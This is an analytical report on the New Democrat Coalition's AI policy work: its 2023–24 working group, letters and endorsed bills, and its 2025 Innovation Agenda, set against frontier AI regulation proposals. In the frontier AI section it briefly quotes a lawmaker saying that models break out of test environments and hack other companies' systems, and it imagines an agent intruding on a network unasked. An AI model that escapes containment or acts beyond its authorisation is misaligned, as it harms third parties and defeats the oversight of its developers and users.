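# The New Democrat Coalition's AI Principles and Policy Framework

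## The coalition and its AI Working Group, 2023 to 2024

The New Democrat Coalition is a caucus of centrist and center-left Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Three House Democrats founded it in 1997. Its members, known as New Dems, tend to favor business, free trade and the technology industry. Politically, they fall between the Congressional Progressive Caucus and the smaller, more conservative Blue Dog Coalition. The coalition had 97 members in August 2023 and 112 in 2026, a little over half of House Democrats.

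The coalition has developed its views on artificial intelligence through two internal groups. The AI Working Group, started in August 2023, endorsed ten bills and wrote letters to companies and the White House. The Innovation and Technology Working Group took over the subject in 2025 and published a broader policy framework, the Innovation Agenda, that July.

### What a House caucus can do

A caucus like the New Democrat Coalition is a voluntary association of legislators. Eckman (2023), in the Congressional Research Service study *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, counted 820 such groups across the House and Senate in 2021 and 2022. Members use them to share information, hear from outside experts, plan strategy on a bill and draw attention to a subject. Under House rules, a caucus has no legal identity of its own and no office space, and it may not accept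 money, goods or services from private donors. Eckman notes that some observers think there are now so many caucuses that each has less influence.

A caucus cannot legislate. Individual members introduce bills, committees decide whether to advance them, and the full House votes. A caucus can endorse a bill and bargain with party leaders or the other party over what its members will support. The New Dems have some bargaining power because they make up half of House Democrats, and Democratic leaders need their votes when the margin is close. But Republicans held the House majority from 2023 through 2026 and decided which bills reached the floor, so on AI the coalition could do little more than endorse and persuade.

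### The working group and its aims

Derek Kilmer of Washington State, the coalition's vice chair for policy, announced the AI Working Group on August 15, 2023, and became its chair. Don Beyer, Jeff Jackson, Sara Jacobs, Susie Lee and Haley Stevens were the vice chairs. The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023) lists 23 members. The coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Holds Roundtable with Carnegie Mellon University* (2023), from six weeks later, gives the number as 24.

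The group aimed to educate members and their staff about AI, mostly by bringing in experts, and to propose short- and long-term policies to improve both innovation and safety. According to the transcript in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Vice Chair for Policy Talks to CNBC* (2023), Kilmer told the business channel on launch day that he worried about AI-generated disinformation and "misuse of advanced AI models", and the reporter added that the group would look at workers who might lose their jobs. Most of the group's later output dealt with disinformation and jobs rather than the misuse of advanced models.

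The education half of the program relied on monthly meetings, including the September 2023 roundtable with Carnegie Mellon faculty. In July 2024 Stevens took three colleagues to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in Maryland. NIST houses the federal office that tests AI models. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute, and it is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The New Democrat Coalition's account of the trip, *New Dems Visit National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024), lists AI infrastructure, regulation, manufacturing and medicine as the topics and does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

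### Two letters

In November 2023 Kilmer and 30 other New Dems sent the group's first letter to the chief executives of twelve AI and social media companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The full text, in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Chair Leads Letter to Social Media* (2023), is a long questionnaire about deceptive synthetic media, meaning realistic fake images, audio and video. The signers asked how the companies detected and labeled such material, whether they penalized users who removed the labels, and what rules they had for election content. They set a deadline of December 8.

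The New Democrat Coalition wrote to the heads of the leading AI laboratories but asked them only about fakes. It did not ask how the companies tested their models for other dangers before release. In July 2024 the coalition wrote that the replies had informed the group's approach, but it did not describe them.

The second letter, dated March 26, 2024, concerned President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, a long set of instructions to federal agencies. Stevens and Kilmer led the letter, which was addressed to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A total of 38 lawmakers signed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers seek details on Biden administration's AI workforce efforts*.

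In *New Dem AI Working Group Leads Letter on Biden Admin's Executive Order* (2024), which the coalition published, the signers backed the order and pressed for more of three things already in it: AI expertise inside the government, retraining for workers whose jobs AI would change, and a more diverse AI workforce. They argued that the risks of AI in banking differ from those in national security or manufacturing, so agencies need people who understand each field and the budgets to hire and keep them. They supported their call for retraining with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect 40% of jobs worldwide and nearly 60% in advanced economies. In calling for a more diverse workforce, they pointed to reports of unfair results from AI in financial services, law enforcement and hiring.

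The signers then asked which jobs were most urgent to fill under the National AI Talent Surge, the government's hiring drive. They asked how the Labor Department would get advice on AI to small employers as well as large ones, and what part unions would have. They also asked how the office would include historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and rural areas in its training programs.

Biden's order also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. That was the closest the federal government had come to regulating frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The letter's signers supported the order as a whole, but none of their questions were about this requirement.

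When the coalition summed up the group's work that July, it mentioned the companies' replies to the November letter but did not say whether Prabhakar's office had answered Kilmer and Stevens's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made most of the questions moot.

### The ten bills of May 2024

The working group's main product was a slate of ten endorsed bills, which it published in May 2024. Each bill had to have a New Dem among its leaders and support from both parties. The table takes its sponsors and summaries from the New Democrat Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements* and orders the bills by how much they would require of anyone outside government.

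| Bill | Coalition sponsor | Main effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (H.R. 3369) | Josh Harder | Commerce Department study of audits and similar checks on AI | Study or guidance |
| Jobs of the Future Act (H.R. 4498) | Darren Soto, Lisa Blunt Rochester | Federal report on AI and the workforce | Study or guidance |
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act (H.R. 5808) | Brittany Pettersen | Task force on AI in financial services | Study or guidance |
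| Global Internet Freedom Act (H.R. 8309) | Sara Jacobs | Coverage of internet freedom in State Department human rights reports | Study or guidance |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (H.R. 8353) | Chrissy Houlahan | Voluntary guidelines for election offices | Study or guidance |
| Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act (H.R. 4755) | Haley Stevens | Research and training in privacy technology | Research or education |
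| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) | Don Beyer | Shared computing power and data for researchers | Research or education |
| Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act (H.R. 6791) | Lisa Blunt Rochester | AI literacy in schools, colleges and community programs | Research or education |
| QUIET Act (H.R. 7123) | Eric Sorensen | Disclosure of AI in robocalls and robotexts | Rule for private conduct |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8384) | Derek Kilmer | Ban on deceptive AI media about federal candidates | Rule for private conduct |

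Half of the bills on the slate would produce a document or a panel. Harder's bill comes closest to overseeing AI developers. The version that reached the House calendar, the *AI Accountability Act* (2023), defines an "accountability measure" as any mechanism, such as an audit, assessment or certification, that is meant to give assurance that a system is trustworthy. A Commerce Department official would study such measures, hold public meetings and send Congress recommendations within 18 months, but no company would have to undergo an audit. Despite its tough title, Pettersen's bill would have its task force only do research and report to Congress. Jacobs's bill is hard to classify as an AI bill, because the coalition's own summary of it does not mention AI.

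The CREATE AI Act, one of the research and education bills, had 55 cosponsors, eight of them Republicans. No other bill on the slate had more than eight cosponsors. The act would write into law the National AI Research Resource, a cloud service that gives researchers free or cheap access to computing power and datasets. The National Science Foundation had been running a pilot version since January 2024. The bill responds to concern that training an advanced model now costs so much that universities may drop out of the field. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later took over as lead sponsor, said in 2026 that without such a resource, advanced research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies.

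Only Sorensen's and Kilmer's bills would restrict what private people do, and they would apply to callers and campaigners rather than to the companies that build AI models. Sorensen's QUIET Act would require anyone using AI to imitate a human in a robocall or robotext to disclose it, and would raise penalties for those who use AI to impersonate someone to defraud. Kilmer's bill would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 to forbid materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates in political ads and fundraising. The Hill's *New Democrat Coalition backs slate of AI bills* similarly distinguished at the time between bills that would have agencies study AI or boost research and bills with more direct requirements.

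The large gap in the slate is that none of the ten bills would place a duty on the developers of frontier AI. The bills would not require licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before building or releasing a model, and they would not make tests or reports compulsory. By comparison, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The coalition's summaries also don't mention preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which became the main dispute in AI policy two years later. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had belonged to the 2023 working group, put preemption before the House in a proposal that Kelley (2026) covered in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

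It would be unfair to blame the New Dems for all of this. Their requirement of bipartisan support ruled out a good deal in a Republican House. When the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, recommended them because "they don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Congress as a whole was also at an early stage on AI. The House had set up a bipartisan AI task force only in February 2024, and the Senate's Democratic leader had released guidance on AI regulation just a week before the coalition's announcement. Kilmer, the working group's chairman, himself called the bills "only the first steps" in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation to Ensure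 Responsible Development*.

### What became of the bills

None of the ten bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, when any bill that had not passed both chambers expired.

Two of the bills had already made substantial progress before the coalition endorsed them. Harder's study bill cleared its committee 50 to 0 in July 2023, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023), and then sat on the House calendar. Stevens's privacy bill passed the full House 354 to 36 in April 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *House Passes the Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*, but went no further than a Senate committee. The Hill wrote in May that neither chamber had passed any AI bills, which is true only if Stevens's bill, which covers research on privacy technology, does not count as one. The Senate versions of the two election bills had also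 cleared committee a week before the endorsement.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of the CREATE AI Act on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed on September 11. That day, Axios (2024) described the bill as ready for floor action in both chambers, but neither voted on it.

At least five of the ten came back in the next Congress:

- Sorensen's robocall bill returned first, on February 5, 2025, in the announcement *Sorensen Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on AI Robocalls* (2025). It is now H.R. 1027.
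- Harder's study followed on February 27 as the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2025), H.R. 1694.
- Pettersen's financial task force, the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025), H.R. 1734, came back the same day. Its backers ranged from Republicans to the New York progressive Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.
- The CREATE AI Act became H.R. 2385 in March 2025.
- Kilmer's election bill found a new sponsor in Julie Johnson of Texas, who introduced it in September 2025 as the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), H.R. 5272.

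Of these bills, the CREATE AI Act has made the most progress. Obernolte now leads it with Beyer as a cosponsor, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Many of the Democrats are New Dems. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, after accepting an amendment to make the shared resources interoperable. The amendment came from Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another member of the 2023 working group. As of early September, the House had not taken up the bill.

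At the same session the committee approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, which no bill on the 2024 slate would have done for its predecessor. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts the center's 2026 funding at up to $10 million and the bill's figure at $20 million a year. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

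The coalition's endorsement seems to have done little for any of these bills. The most successful one had many cosponsors and the support of senior Republicans from the start, and most of the others have not advanced. Congress has passed little AI legislation in any case. In February 2026, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI legislation listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent (Steptoe, 2026). That bill was not on the coalition's list of endorsed legislation.

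### The reorganization of 2025

The working group no longer existed when the bills it had endorsed were reintroduced. Kilmer did not run for reelection in 2024, and Jackson left the House to become attorney general of North Carolina. On February 26, 2025, the coalition, now chaired by Brad Schneider of Illinois, announced nine working groups for the new Congress in *New Dems Lay Out Vision & Policy Platform for 119th Congress* (2025). The Innovation and Technology Working Group had two task forces, one for AI and one for digital assets, chiefly cryptocurrency.

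Sam Liccardo, a first-term member from Silicon Valley, became chair of the new group. He had just succeeded Anna Eshoo in Congress, the Democrat who introduced the original CREATE AI Act. Two members of the 2023 group took charge of related task forces, Foushee on AI and Pettersen on digital assets. Beyer moved to a task force on trade and tariffs.

The coalition also changed how it described the work. In 2023 and 2024 it had repeatedly spoken of leadership in AI "innovation and safety". The new group's remit was to foster American leadership in emerging technologies, with respect for intellectual property and "responsible development and deployment", and no longer included the word "safety". One sentence on a website is weak evidence of a change of mind. The policy that Liccardo, Foushee and Pettersen wrote, which they released on July 24, 2025 with the announcement *New Dems Release Innovation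 Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (2025), is better evidence.

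## What the 2025 Innovation Agenda asks for on AI

The New Democrat Coalition's *Innovation Agenda* is seven pages long and devotes about one page to AI. The rest covers trade, taxes, housing, drug prices, cryptocurrency, defense contracts and more. Several of those parts are also relevant to AI, mainly the ones on research, workers, privacy and defense. Most of the proposals are only a sentence or two long.

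### The argument behind it

Liccardo (2025) made the case for an agenda in a newspaper column, *Democrats need an innovation agenda to win back Silicon Valley tech leaders*, nine days before the release. He recalled that business and technology leaders had complained to him about the Biden years throughout his 2024 campaign. They objected to heavy-handed antitrust enforcement, slow Medicare approvals and regulation through lawsuits. Most of all they disliked "tech-bashing", meaning the treatment of every young company as if it were Amazon. Liccardo largely agreed with them but argued that Trump had been worse. He wrote that the administration had imposed on-and-off tariffs, defunded laboratories and expelled foreign students, all measures China might have chosen if it had set out to ruin American innovation.

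He also argued for moving quickly, saying that China would write the rules for the rest of the century if it won the race to quantum computing or to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

The coalition's text opens with the same rivalry. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek revealed ways to get more out of limited computing power. Many people called this a new "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The New Dems argue that there have been several Sputniks, in fields such as energy storage, hypersonic missiles and electric vehicles. They see a growing Chinese advantage in seven of ten advanced industries and, citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in 57 of 64 critical technologies. The institute's tracker counts highly cited research papers, so it measures strength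 in research more than in products. The New Dems also list the fight against polio among America's responses to Sputnik, but the first polio vaccine came out in 1955.

The agenda also had a domestic motive. Axios, which received the text first, reported that the New Dems recognized their party had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley. In the agenda, they complain that attacking technology companies has become a "poll-driven electoral strategy" on all sides. They also criticize Trump's treatment of universities and research agencies, and Liccardo told Axios that Trump's was "the most anti-innovation administration in American history". So the New Dems are courting the industry while opposing the president, on the theory that his tariffs, research cuts and immigration limits have given technology companies a reason to return to the Democrats.

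The New Dems present AI here as a race to win and a source of growth. They write that America faces "many existential threats", but their examples of the challenges that innovation must address are climate change, pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Seven principles and seven priorities

The first of the coalition's seven principles is that US technological leadership matters for security and the economy. The second is openness to ideas, people and markets, in deliberate contrast to Trump. The third, fourth and fifth are promises to prepare for the harm new technology does to people by retraining workers, to make regulation predictable and uniform, and to respect the unusual capital needs of young companies. The sixth, oddly for a policy document, "embraces" the technology industry's "historically enlightened self-interest" in lobbying for immigration, housing and climate policies. The last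 is that government should itself innovate and make decisions faster.

None of the seven is about safety, privacy or civil rights, although the paragraph that introduces them does mention "protecting our citizens". Those subjects come up in the seven policy priorities:

1. Research and development
2. Regulation and open markets
3. The workforce
4. Leadership in AI
5. Online privacy, safety and cybersecurity
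6. Infrastructure, including data centers and housing
7. National resilience and governance

Sam Liccardo's *An Innovation Agenda* (2025), an undated draft on his campaign website, appears to be an earlier version of the same text. It shares whole paragraphs with the July document and cites an older, lower count of the technologies in which China leads. The differences suggest what changed once other New Dems had worked on the text. Liccardo's draft had six principles and lacked the later promise to prepare for the harm technology does to people. It also pledged to "empower the innovator without bolstering the oligarchs", which the July document omits.

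### What the provisions commit anyone to

The New Dems do not specify a budget for any proposal or the size of any tax credit or fine. The only specific dollar figure in the document is the $1.9 trillion federal deficit. They name some laws and agencies, but unevenly, as the table shows.

| Subject | Laws or programs named | Federal bodies named | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | CHIPS and Science Act, Inflation Reduction Act | National Institutes of Health, National Science Foundation, Energy and Commerce departments, NIST | Research funding, tax breaks |
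| Workers | Title I school funding, Child Tax Credit, existing visa categories | None | Tax credits, grants, visas |
| Transparency | None | CAISI | Research incentives, testing standards |
| Privacy and child safety | None | None | A new statute, contents unstated |
| Civil rights | None | None | None |
| National security | Other Transaction Authority | Defense Department, Defense Innovation Unit | Changes to purchasing |

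The 2025 Innovation Agenda names a particular type of defense contract and a particular visa for spouses, but no law or agency that would stop an AI system from discriminating. The New Dems were willing to be specific where they wanted to be, though a caucus outline does not need the detail of a bill, and the coalition said it would draft legislation later.

### Research, computing and competition

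The New Dems' most concrete request on innovation is for Congress to increase research budgets at the agencies in the table and protect them from what the coalition calls the administration's severe cuts. They also want to protect two 2022 laws, the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean energy.

On AI itself, the 2025 Innovation Agenda supports federal research money and wider access for universities, especially public ones, to computing power, expertise and "AI-ready data". The CREATE AI Act, from the coalition's 2024 slate, would provide this. The agenda does not mention the bill, which is strange, since a reader in Congress could act on a bill number more easily than on a general wish for access.

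The New Dems also want Congress to avoid new regulations that would add to the largest AI companies' advantages over smaller ones. The worry is reasonable, because a company like Google can afford a compliance department and a ten-person startup usually can't. But Congress could satisfy this clause either by writing strict rules that exempt small developers or by not writing the rules at all, and the New Dems do not choose between these quite different policies.

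The 2025 Innovation Agenda would do little to shrink the largest companies' existing lead. It wants antitrust enforcers to focus on conduct that harms consumers, "not on firm size". It would encourage dominant platforms to work with rival services and let users take their data elsewhere, which could help smaller competitors, though encouragement is weaker than a requirement. Public computing for universities would help researchers, but the agenda does not propose it for startups.

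For data centers, the coalition proposes faster permits for expanding the electric grid. It also proposes tax incentives for sustainable energy, lower emissions and lower water use, but does not say how much cleaner or more water-efficient a data center would have to be to qualify.

### Workers

The agenda's most developed policy idea is in its worker provisions. Employers would receive tax credits for investing in community college courses that teach technical skills, and would commit to hiring people from those programs. The hiring commitment matters most because it gives employers a reason to pay for training that leads to a real job. The New Dems do not say how many people a company would have to hire, or what would happen if it hired none.

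The 2025 Innovation Agenda also calls for federal investment in apprenticeships, on-the-job training and better labor market data. It would let schools use federal grants and Title I money, the main federal aid for schools in poor areas, more flexibly to teach computer science, robotics and the basics of AI. To help parents work, it supports a refundable Child Tax Credit, which pays out even to families that owe no income tax.

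The plan would also bring in workers from abroad. The New Dems would create a "start-up visa" for founders and lift the per-country caps on employment-based visas, which leave applicants from large countries such as India waiting for years. They would expand H-4 visas, which go to the families of skilled foreign workers, and work permits for spouses. Dreamers, young immigrants who came to the country as children, would get conditional permanent residence. Liccardo's draft would also have lifted the caps on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The coalition left that out without explanation, perhaps because it fit poorly with the new promises to American workers.

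These measures would help people into jobs, but beyond retraining they offer little to someone who has already lost a job to AI. The agenda includes no wage insurance or extension of unemployment benefits. The New Dems write that "workers should be prioritized" as companies develop technology, but they propose no limit on how an employer may use AI to monitor, rank or dismiss people. Axios opened its report on the agenda with the coalition's claim to center middle-class workers, but judging by the provisions, the agenda does so mainly by offering them training.

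### Transparency

The New Dems want incentives for research into "technically feasible mechanisms" for transparency and explainability in AI systems that affect consumers. Explainability means being able to give a usable account of why a system produced a particular result, such as a refused loan. Universities and permanent government bodies without regulatory power would do some of this research. The coalition's example of such a body is CAISI, the federal testing center at NIST.

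The call for a permanent center is a real commitment, though a small one. CAISI had no basis in law when the agenda came out, so an administration could have closed it without asking Congress. A permanent center would be harder to close. But the New Dems specify that it should be "non-regulatory", so it could study a model and publish its findings but not order changes.

The coalition also wants Congress to support "transparency standards" and common frameworks for testing models, within a broader approach that rejects licensing and relies on voluntary cooperation. At the launch, Rep. Valerie Foushee described this as support for a federal framework for privacy and technical transparency standards. The agenda does not specify what developers would disclose, to whom, or whether disclosure would be mandatory.

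Liccardo's draft contained a firmer rule. As an example of how Congress should begin regulating AI, it proposed requiring watermarks, which are embedded marks that identify images and voices as AI-generated. The proposal fit the coalition's earlier work, since Kilmer and his colleagues had questioned companies about labels for synthetic media in 2023. The July text replaces the watermark requirement with support for transparency standards. It still calls on Congress to penalize fraud and deception that use AI, but it doesn't name any mark or label that companies would have to apply.

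### Privacy, child safety and civil rights

The New Dems ask for a "consumer privacy statute" and "sensible" federal protections for children online, and they want companies to build privacy into their products from the start. This is one of the few places where they plainly want binding rules for private companies, though it is also among their least detailed requests. They do not name a bill or an enforcing agency, or say whether people could sue a company that broke the law, an issue that has divided Congress for years. They also don't mention AI in the privacy provisions, so it is unclear whether a company could train a model on personal data without asking people first.

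The civil rights passage uses much stronger language. AI applications in health care, finance and education "must be specifically designed to address and not perpetuate existing disparities". Diagnostic tools must work well across racial groups, and educational systems must help students rather than hold them back. In the workforce section, the New Dems write that technology companies "must" recruit more widely at every level, through partnerships with community colleges, historically Black colleges, Hispanic-serving institutions and tribal colleges. Companies must also ensure that their AI ethics advisory boards are diverse.

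The agenda sets all of this as a goal but includes no way to enforce it. Under it, a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool with a higher error rate for Black patients would face no test, report or fine. The New Dems could have asked for testing by race before a tool goes on sale, or for agencies to apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions, but they did neither. The passage also leaves out policing and hiring, which the March 2024 letter to the White House had raised.

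Liccardo's draft contains neither the equity passage nor the recruitment passage. Other members or staff probably asked for them, and Foushee praised the parts on equitable access and talent pipelines at the launch. That may explain why the two passages read like statements of principle added to a document about growth. They still set the coalition apart from the White House in July 2025.

### National security

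The New Dems treat China as a "competitive adversary" but warn that stalling trade with it would hurt American consumers and manufacturers. They devote one sentence to export controls, the rules that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, which they say should "balance national security with the imperative for flexibility and global competitiveness". Almost anyone could agree with this, including a company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China and an official who wants to stop it. The agenda does not mention chips in this context. Liccardo's draft took a clearer position, favoring "carrots" such as government purchases over prohibitions on sales to China, but the coalition removed that position.

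Defense procurement gets far more attention. The New Dems write that the Defense Department's way of buying technology "is broken", and they want the department to describe what it needs without dictating how a supplier should build it. They would have it buy more commercial products and give a larger role to the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for bringing in commercial technology. The department would also make more use of Other Transaction Authority, a power to sign contracts outside the usual purchasing rules. The New Dems would also help companies survive the gap between building a prototype and winning a production order. An AI startup hoping to sell to the military would welcome these changes. The agenda sets no conditions on what the military may do with the AI it buys.

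The coalition also supports quantum-resistant encryption, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be too hard for even a quantum computer to solve. The government would encourage private companies to switch by giving preference to suppliers that use it. Liccardo's draft would also have ordered federal agencies to adopt common cryptography standards, but the coalition replaced that mandate with encouragement, as it did with watermarks.

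### The White House plan of the day before

President Trump released his AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day before the New Dems published their agenda. The two documents overlap more than Axios suggested when it described Trump's as a plan for deregulation, technology exports, data centers and action against "woke" AI. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House also wanted retraining for displaced workers, a testing role for CAISI and more computing power for researchers.

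The White House was more specific about research, partly because a president, unlike a caucus, can assign work to agencies. It proposed a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to make AI systems easier to understand and control. It also planned to expand the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the service at the center of the CREATE AI Act. The New Dems had a better argument about funding, because the administration was announcing these plans while Congress prepared deep cuts to the science agencies that would carry them out.

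The New Dems and the White House disagreed most sharply over equity. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The White House also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "ideological bias". A company that followed the New Dems' advice would design its systems to reduce racial disparities and put diverse members on its ethics board, but if it had government contracts, the White House's approach might well make it hesitate to publicize either step.

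The third difference is about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House wanted to encourage them, partly because startups and academics can use them without depending on a large company. Liccardo's draft had also supported them where national security allowed. The final text does not mention them, although they are among the more obvious ways to help the smaller competitors the coalition wants to protect.

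### Later texts

Every page of the agenda was labeled "Version 1," which suggested that a revision would follow. None seems to have appeared by December 2026. In September 2026, the *Innovation* page on Sam Liccardo's official website still presented the agenda without mentioning a second version.

The New Democrat Coalition's *Workforce & Education Agenda*, published in January 2026, proposes teaching students to use AI and protecting their personal data. The coalition wants AI tools to support teachers without replacing them, and education professionals to decide whether to use them at all. It also suggests using AI to forecast which skills employers will need. The coalition gives AI in schools more thought here than it gave any single use of AI in the Innovation Agenda, but it again doesn't specify the rules on student data.

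In May 2026 the coalition combined its existing platforms into a governing agenda, *New Dems' American Promise*. It reprints the Innovation Agenda's principles and AI provisions almost word for word, with a new introduction. There, the New Dems drop DeepSeek and the complaint about tech-bashing, and instead accuse Trump of eliminating 25,000 scientists from federal agencies and favoring industries that enrich him personally. They also promise, in a one-line summary, to establish AI "guardrails that protect workers and consumers", but they did not change the provisions to match.

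The governing agenda adds a list of bills, which the Innovation Agenda lacked. Two are directly about AI: the CREATE AI Act, which the Innovation Agenda had not mentioned by name, and Foushee's Expanding AI Voices Act, which would create partnerships with universities to build AI expertise among groups with low representation in science and technology. A third bill would let foreign graduates with advanced science degrees apply for permanent residence, and a fourth would protect households from electricity costs that data centers drive up. The list has no bill on consumer privacy or children's online safety, the two areas in which the Innovation Agenda had most clearly asked Congress for new law.

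## Frontier AI and state laws: the agenda beside the bills of 2026

The New Dems' Innovation Agenda addresses frontier AI in two sentences. It advises Congress against "imposing licensing and registration mandates or strictly regulating model development" and recommends standards for transparency and testing instead. It also calls for penalties on people who misuse AI, but allows exceptions for the development of models that may be inherently dangerous.

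### The clause, step by step

Registration is a lighter burden than licensing because a developer only has to tell the government that a model exists. The New Dems reject both, although registration would show officials which models to look at. The word "strictly" leaves room for some other light regulation of development, but they give no example of a rule that would be light enough.

The New Dems want Congress to start by defining "undesirable outcomes", meaning the harms it wants to prevent. Congress would then regulate "incrementally", supporting transparency standards and frameworks for testing models and agreeing on further steps as it learned more. They do not say how long this should take or what kind of event should prompt the next step.

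The agenda's examples of misuse are fraud, deception and invasions of privacy, all of which have a human wrongdoer. If a thief cloned a customer's voice to steal from a bank account, the law would punish the thief and not the maker of the voice software, which is how it treats most general tools. This approach is usually sensible, but it works less well when nobody has misused anything. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that the companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If an AI agent broke into a network without being asked to by its user, the user would have committed no fraud, and the agenda has no rule for the developer.

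The exception might cover such a case. The New Dems would allow it "case-by-case" for models that "may inherently pose some form of threat (i.e., Artificial General Intelligence)". Read literally, "i.e." limits the exception to AGI. They probably meant "e.g.", because "some form of threat" is much broader. A model that was superb at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else could be a threat without being AGI. The New Dems don't define AGI, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

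The exception also leaves out who would decide. Congress would almost certainly be too slow if it had to pass a law for each dangerous model. An agency could act faster, but the only one the New Dems name in this part of the agenda is CAISI, which they want to keep "non-regulatory".

The principles also give no test for which models "may" pose "some form of threat". Almost any capable model may, so whoever decided would need a threshold, which Congress can write. A House draft of June 2026 defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

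The government's power under the exception is just as unclear. It is worded as an exception to the rule against penalizing "the underlying tools", so it might allow only fines for the developer. It might also permit licensing, which the New Dems reject one sentence earlier, or an order to stop training. The difference matters because a fine would come after the damage and a stop order before it.

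Making an exception for a model before its release is also difficult in practice, because officials have to know about the model first. Without registration or mandatory reporting, they would have to rely on the developer to come forward.

### Voluntary testing and CAISI

Under the agenda, officials would learn about a model mainly through voluntary testing. The New Dems want the government to keep in regular contact with developers, develop shared tests with them, and offer a place or resources to test technology before release "without penalty".

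The phrase presumably means that the government would not punish a company for what the tests revealed. Such a promise makes sense, because a company that expects a fine for every bad result will test less, or test in private, and officials will learn nothing. But the New Dems do not separate punishing a company from stopping a release. If testers found that a model could walk an amateur through making a pathogen, the government could waive any fine and still require a fix, but the agenda would let the company release the model without one.

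CAISI, now called CAISSI, already does much of this work. In June 2025, a month before the agenda came out, NIST (2025) described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name matches President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces that campaign to a White House action of September 2026. Many people in Washington still use the old abbreviation.

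The renaming seems to have changed little about the center's job. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. So it remains non-regulatory, as the New Dems wanted. As of mid-September, it still lacked the permanence they also wanted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported then that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

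Any testing program also depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one plan for checking models before release, argues that such a check binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with their models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The New Dems did not say how large CAISI should be.

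The Trump administration tried something close to the New Democrats' voluntary model in June 2026. An executive order invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They also write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. The Republican White House had spent much of 2025 fighting AI regulation, but on this point it had now gone further than the New Democrats.

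### Regulating uses or regulating development

The best argument for the New Dems' approach begins with how general these models are. The same system can draft a phishing email or a hospital newsletter, and its developer can't know which one a customer will want. Harm is easier to see and prove once someone has used the model, and courts have long experience with fraud. Rules on development, by contrast, require officials to predict which technical features will matter in two years, and they may guess wrong.

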